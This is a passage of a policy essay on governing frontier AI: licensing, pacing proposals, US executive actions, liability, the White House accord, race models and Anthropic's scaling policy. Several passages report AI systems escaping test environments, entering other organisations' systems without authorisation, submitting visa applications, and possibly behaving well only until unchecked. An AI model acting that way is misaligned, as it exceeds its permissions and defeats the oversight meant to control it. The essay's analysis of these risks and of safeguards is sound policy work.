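Only Congress could set up such a system. Mark and Scher expect judges to apply the major questions doctrine, which prevents an agency from deciding matters of great economic and political importance without clear authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the agency would have to follow normal rulemaking procedures, and they worry that AI would advance faster than the agency could make rules.

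Developers might also argue that the First Amendment protects a model as speech. The closest precedent concerns an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, Daniel Bernstein, sued in the 1990s because arms-export rules required him to get a government licence before publishing it. A district court agreed that the requirement restricted his speech. The appeals court was less willing to protect object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine and that people don't read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. That seems wise, because safeguards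 such as quick access to a judge would make the system fairer whether or not weights are speech.

Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a permit system with proper procedures. Restrictions on research papers would be much harder to defend in court. Judges would presume them unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Secrecy can matter, as it did in 1940, when physicists in the United States held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and could never obtain enough of it. But the physicists who held back the paper did so voluntarily. An American licensing law could control models much more easily than the methods for making them, and the treaty's ban on research would face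 the same difficulty in American courts.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In January 2026 Amodei thought it was basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was calling for AI development to slow down, as Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which made progress drastically faster. The second was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which led him to think that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

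He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who would check that the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

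Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November and set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports them in some detail:

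- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
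- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block models is effectively licensing. It goes further than Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block only deployment. This is an improvement because a model can do damage before its developer releases it.

One version of the speed limit is a waiting period, during which a company can't use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If a company produced a new model every four months, that wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and by less if researchers kept working with the older model in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait a small first step. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve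 security and alignment. Amodei considers that delay substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Pacing differs from licensing because it limits the industry's overall speed. A licensing office judges each model separately and could approve ten models in a year if each passed its tests. A pacing rule might delay the tenth, even if it passed, because people hadn't had time to understand the first nine. A pause would stop all ten. Amodei's package combines licensing with pacing.

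Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. But he also thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead to China if it blocks exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cuts off China's remote access to data centres and stops the theft of American methods. This weakens his first reason, because the same measures would also protect the American lead during a short pause. They might not protect it during a long one, so his argument is stronger against the treaty, which could last for decades, than against a halt of a few months.

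Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely matters more, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that he asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers make the risks worse, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, an honest licensing office would have to refuse every application from the leading companies, and licensing would become a pause.

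Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Another academic thought some Republicans might cooperate.

### Disclosure laws

Existing laws in California and Europe mostly require companies to disclose and manage risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, so a company with a weak framework could comply by following it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal released alongside Amodei's June essay, argues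 that such transparency is no longer enough.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later require the developer to restrict or recall it. This leaves the burden of proof with officials, who have to find the danger before they can act. China comes closer to licensing. Companies there must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment is largely about what the chatbot might say.

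### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States acquired something like a licensing system in the summer of 2026, although President Trump had just ruled one out. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for "covered frontier models". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that a developer may ask the government whether its model counts as one. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from a statute.

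Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped a release by another means, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that this forced the company to disable both models for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards. The models were available again the next day.

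OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, quotes OpenAI's objection to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. That month a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials deciding which companies could use the newest models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

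Commentators on both left and right have called this a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) did so on the day OpenAI limited its launch, and Adam Conner made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They seem right about the effect on the leading companies. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that is afraid to refuse a request will treat it much like a legal requirement.

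As licensing, though, the administration's framework has large gaps. It applies to releases, not to training or internal use. The administration finished it around the start of August, and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American models with downloadable weights are exempt, even though a government can't recall them.

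The rules are also secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 of the records it had found. These are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages that told AI companies which partners could have early access (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The government cited national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. It refused despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

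In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. WSGR Data Advisor warns that developers have little ability to challenge the government's decision that a model is covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision.

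The episode shows that licensing doesn't have to be slow. The government stopped two models in a day and released them in under three weeks. But it acted that quickly partly by leaving out the published standard and the appeal. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, review by judges and perhaps a congressional override. Even if the same officials ran the system, with the same grudges and favourites, they would have to give reasons that a court could examine, which would be a modest improvement.

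### What happened with drugs and reactors

Thalidomide is the best example of how requiring approval before sale can prevent harm. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had very few cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, repeatedly told the manufacturer that it had not shown the drug to be safe. At the time, a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency didn't object within a fixed period, so she had to keep sending the application back as incomplete. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

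In a well-known 1973 critique of the 1962 law, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he blamed the law for the whole drop. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Later critics noted that the decline had begun before 1962. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, though productivity fell less there than in the United States. The law probably did reduce innovation, but by less than Peltzman thought.

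Peltzman's finding is also weaker evidence against AI licensing than it looks. He mainly measured the cost of making companies prove that drugs work. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the older safety rule. Amodei's proposal resembles that older rule, because it would require testing models for a few severe dangers and leave customers to decide whether the models are useful.

The examiners' fear of blame is more worrying. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide will become notorious, while patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom learn that it could have saved them. Delay would also be more disruptive in AI than in medicine. Amodei says drugs usually take 7–8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Leading AI companies are a few months apart, so even a one-year review would amount to a pause for the company under review.

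Nuclear power shows how an approval system can stop an industry almost completely. American regulators issued no permits for new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, though slower growth in electricity demand and expensive borrowing also contributed. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that building costs had risen sharply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. So licensing doesn't have to make reactors unaffordable, but they are much more likely to become unaffordable when regulators change the requirements halfway through construction, as American regulators often did.

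For decades American power companies needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation, because state and county officials refused to take part in the evacuation plan. Regulators later offered a combined licence to reduce the risk of building a plant that couldn't open. AI developers would face the same risk if they needed permission to train a model and then permission to release it. But a combined licence wouldn't suit AI, because the regulator would have to approve the release before anyone knew what the model could do. With separate permits, investors would have to accept that a company might spend a billion dollars on a model and never sell it.

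### Whether the examiners would know enough

Licensing depends on the regulator's judgement. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, examined the main proposals for American AI regulation. They doubted that the government had the expertise to run a licensing system, since hardly any new AI PhDs take government jobs. They also thought officials would struggle to turn a broad aim such as safety into testable requirements.

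The June order hasn't removed these doubts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as designing the tests. Embedded evaluators and licensed private testers would help, because a regulator could use their knowledge without hiring all of them. More money would also help. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and over the following decade review times fell by roughly half. AI companies that spend a billion dollars on a training run could afford a fee too.

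Even better-paid examiners would lack some of the science they need. They can already measure fairly directly whether a model can break into a computer network. But Kokotajlo worries about a capable model that behaves well only until it no longer needs to, and that problem affects licensing tests as much as a company's own. Examiners might catch nearly all models with dangerous hacking abilities but very few models of that kind, and nobody knows how to measure how many they would miss.

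## The case for markets, courts and voluntary commitments

People who would leave frontier AI to the firms point out that nobody knows how to test for some of the worst dangers, a problem that licensing hasn't solved. Without that knowledge, an official deciding whether to approve a model is guessing, and so is a legislature that halts every model. Supporters of laissez-faire would leave each decision to the people who know the model best, let competition and experience correct their mistakes, and have the courts make them pay for any damage.

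### Knowledge, experiment and delay

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people on the spot and goes out of date before they can pass it to a central planner. AI companies fit this description well, because their engineers watch a model fail in small ways for months before any outsider uses it and leave much of what they learn unwritten. Zhang doubts that officials can gather such information or react to it in time, and thinks that firms under enough competitive pressure keep making their systems safer without being told to.

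Zhang adds that self-regulation works especially well when ordinary users can see the improvement and want it. If a chatbot invents legal cases, lawyers notice and switch to another one. But those lawyers can't tell whether the chatbot would help a stranger make a weapon, and they have little reason to pay extra for one that wouldn't. So Zhang's argument is strong for everyday reliability but much weaker for rare disasters that mostly hurt other people.

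Large business customers can partly fill this gap by insisting on an audit before they buy. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that a startup called AIUC published a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 companies.

Belrose argues that a pause would backfire, largely because it would hamper alignment research. Engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they watch it misbehave, work out why, and change it. A pause would confine researchers to models whose faults they already know. Writing in 2023, Belrose cited the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as evidence of what a pause would do. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory and argued about philosophy, which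 Belrose thinks achieved very little and may have misled people.

Belrose also thinks AI models are easier to align than children, because engineers can read and change every number in a model, while parents can't inspect the connections in a child's brain. Training uses this access to adjust each number in whatever direction most improves the model's score. Belrose expects training to remove any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan wouldn't improve the score. Scher and colleagues are pessimistic because nobody can read a model's goals from its numbers.

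The main question is whether a model that scores well in training will behave well elsewhere, and it doesn't always. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Belrose could fairly reply that engineers learned about this fault by running capable models, as the argument predicts.

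This argument works best against an early halt. Even Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, but a pause today would leave them with far better models to study. Belrose also assumes progress will be gradual, and attributes almost all of the risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps, which give people no time to learn from one model before the next arrives. He fears that ending a pause would cause such a jump. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei says, an unrestrained race could cause one too, and Belrose's reasoning would then support pacing.

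Leaving decisions to firms also means that one firm's mistake doesn't bind the others. Suppose five developers independently judge whether a new technique is safe, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If the technique is good, the world loses it only if all five reject it, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A regulator with half their error rate would still block it 10% of the time.

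If the technique is catastrophically dangerous, though, one developer who wrongly goes ahead is enough to cause a catastrophe. The probability that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 10% for the regulator. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Real developers copy one another, so their errors are less independent than in this calculation, and both the benefit and the risk of having many decision-makers are smaller. Still, having many decision-makers helps when society can survive the failures and copy the successes, as it can with nearly all software. But it increases the risk from the dangers that worry Scher and colleagues, because society might not survive a single failure.

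Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, care most about what would be lost by waiting. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 3 million avoidable deaths, and anyone who proposes a pause without counting them is treating delay as harmless. Delay would also reduce economic growth. Investment in data centres has sped up the American economy, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

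But 3 million people are only about 0.04% of the world's population. By this count, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the break-even point would be only 0.75 points. So the deaths from delay aren't enough to justify opposing a pause. An accelerationist also has to believe that the danger is very small or, like Belrose, that a pause wouldn't reduce it.

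In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, described a default under which people may try out a new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. Courts do much of this. A judge examines an accident after it happens, with evidence from both sides, and doesn't have to predict which models will be dangerous. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to act on risks that only its own engineers know about.

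### The accord

The American version of laissez-faire includes a good deal of government. Its centrepiece is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.) The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX. As Mascellino describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

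- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

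The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". According to the text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Deutscher points out that the companies had already adopted several of them, so the accord probably changed less than the ceremony implied.

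It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about boards is looser still, since the companies only "will aim to" have a committee meet by the end of January, according to White House wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

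A public promise can have some legal force even if it is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. A company that signed a voluntary commitment and advertised audits it never carried out might face a similar case. But this legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

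### States, prosecutors and export controls

Several states have turned similar promises into law, and the federal government has tried to stop them. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). Another attempt in Congress failed shortly before Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025 (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

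The order told the attorney general to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no sign by June that the White House had sued a state or withheld money. Addicting Info reports that the Justice Department joined a suit xAI had brought against Colorado in April. The two accounts conflict, unless joining another party's suit doesn't count as suing a state.

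States kept legislating. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously to make developers of large models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. The vote came at least three months before the companies promised Trump something similar.

Congress is still considering bills that would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a draft that would also give AI firms a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in November, though a federal standard has become more likely.

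Firms reasonably complain about the patchwork of state AI laws. A model is the same in every state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country. But a federal override would replace fifty legislatures with one, and anyone who values having many decision-makers because they correct one another's errors should hesitate to do that. An override could also weaken the courts, because most American law on negligence and defective products is state law. If Congress wrote it broadly enough to block ordinary lawsuits, it would remove the check that is supposed to make regulation unnecessary.

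State officials are already using that check. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

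The FTC has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). So an agency with no special power over AI may still influence what companies build. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House's AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), which negotiated the accord's deadlines.

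The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An American company may therefore need a licence to sell chips there for training a frontier model, but it needs no licence to train one itself.

### When liability works

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when firms know more about the risks than officials do, and they are cheaper to run because courts act only when something goes wrong. Rules work better when firms couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when they would often escape being sued. AI companies know more about the risks than officials do, which favours lawsuits. Whether the other considerations also favour lawsuits depends on the type of harm.

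Liability deters a company only if someone suffers an injury that the law recognises and can prove that the company caused it. The company must also have enough money to pay, and a court must still exist to make it pay. If any of these conditions fails, the company will spend too little on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and removes a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, the safeguard would save the company just $15 million in expected damages, and the company would be better off without it.

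| Harm | Recognised injury | Proof of cause | Defendant able to pay | Working court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into another company's computers during a test | Yes | Good, if the developer kept records | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal attacks a hospital with a model downloaded from the internet | Yes | Hard to trace to the developer | Often not | Yes |
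| Machine-written falsehoods degrade public debate | Usually not | Very hard | Unclear | Yes |
| Terrorists start a pandemic with a model's help | Yes | Very hard | No | Probably |
| People permanently lose control of AI | Yes | Irrelevant | No | No |

Liability therefore works best for the harms near the top, which resemble those courts already handle. In the suicide cases, OpenAI can point to everything else that was happening in the user's life. The attorneys general can avoid part of this difficulty, because they don't usually have to prove that a product caused a particular death when they accuse a company of misleading the public. For the worst harms, the threat of a lawsuit gives a company almost no incentive beyond its own wish to survive.

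In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company also risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. If a certain kind of failure causes a thousand accidents that reach court for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each of those accidents would cost the company an extra $10 billion. The company would then have to take the catastrophe into account in advance.

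This is the best answer supporters of liability have, but it gives up much of what made liability attractive. The court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened, which is the kind of guess regulators make. The approach also depends on small accidents happening first, and a model that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped wouldn't cause any.

### What governments do after an accident

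American officials have shown that they will improvise when something alarms them, as they did in June with the export controls on Anthropic's models. In October, after they learned that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, the AI task force, then about a week old, told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the firms.

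The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". But according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), their first official meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules. Companies now face a demand with no published penalty and no clear way to appeal.

An accident that killed thousands of people would quickly lead governments to take much greater powers. The United States enacted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who opposes licensing or a pause because governments abuse their powers should therefore compare the powers those policies require with the powers a frightened government would take after a disaster, which could easily include imposing a sudden halt with no plan for ending it.

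Waiting does have one advantage, because a law written after an accident can address a danger people have seen. Amodei gave a similar reason for opposing early legislation. Licensing wouldn't prevent every accident either, and officials might still panic when an approved model caused one. But they would at least have trained staff, records of the model, and powers that a judge could review.

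## How well companies restrain themselves

How much a government needs to do about frontier AI depends on how careful companies would be if it did nothing. Companies have reason to take too little care, because they would pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe they caused, and they might fall behind a rival if they slowed down to prevent one.

### What a company can lose

Lawsuits should make companies take account of the harm they do to outsiders, but no court can collect more than a company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the consequences. Someone with $30,000 will treat the prospect of a $100,000 judgment exactly like the prospect of a $30,000 one. If p is the chance of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets, society's expected loss is p × H, but the company's is only

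p × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $100 billion. A firm worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10 billion, and other people bear the remaining $90 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk would be worth up to $100 billion to society, but the firm would pay no more than $10 billion for it. If the harm were $100 trillion, the firm would still pay no more than $10 billion.

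Shavell found that the problem is milder when courts hold firms liable only for carelessness. Suppose a firm faces $10 billion in expected liability, and an $8 billion safeguard would halve the risk. If the firm has to pay for every accident, the safeguard saves it only $5 billion and isn't worth buying. If courts excuse any firm that has the safeguard, buying it saves the full $10 billion. But the firm has to know beforehand which precautions a court will accept, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

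Insurance doesn't close the gap either. Full cover for the $10 trillion would cost about $100 billion, and nine-tenths of that premium would cover harm beyond what the firm could pay for on its own. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) examines laws that require firms to hold enough assets or insurance before they take part in a dangerous activity. These laws can reduce risk, but they may also shut out firms with too little money. In this example they would amount to a pause, because no company or insurer has $10 trillion and every firm would be shut out.

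The calculation leaves out the fact that the people who run AI companies don't want to die in a catastrophe. Some of them might spend far more than $10 billion to avoid one. But they may believe that if they hold back, a less careful rival will cause the catastrophe anyway.

### What competition does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

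A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

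s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The paper also has formulas for races in which teams know more. With μ set to 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
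| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here, except that extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and shortcuts gain very little. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many competitors.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows it is weak will skip precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will skip them to stay ahead. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of only 0.2. Frontier companies are probably closest to this case, since they publish test scores with their new models. It would be safer for them to share information about their precautions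 than about their progress.

The percentages themselves mean little, because the model covers a single race for a single prize and leaves out laws and customers. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Companies have less reason to skip precautions where safer AI systems sell better, as Zhang expects for everyday reliability.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race by having 338 people play a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90%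 than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. They also seemed to take more risks when behind, though this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Unlike AI companies, which risk other people's lives, the players risked only their own winnings.

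### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a well-known promise of restraint and later withdrew it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and release if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of capability before it had the right safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar policies.

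On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, using the same reasoning as a team in the race model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

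Anthropic had other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Some safeguards that later models might need, such as protection of the weights against the most capable state hackers, seemed impossible for a company to provide alone.

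The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If all its main competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic will wait until it can match them. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The leader in the race model similarly takes only the precautions that its lead allows.

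The old policy did constrain Anthropic, which had to build filters against chemical and biological misuse before it could release some models. But it never had to pause. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely anyway, partly because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if rivals weren't matching them. They also note that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They conclude that it is better to drop such a promise openly than to keep one that the company won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Rivals had copied the less demanding part of Anthropic's policy, but the pledge to pause had never been tested.

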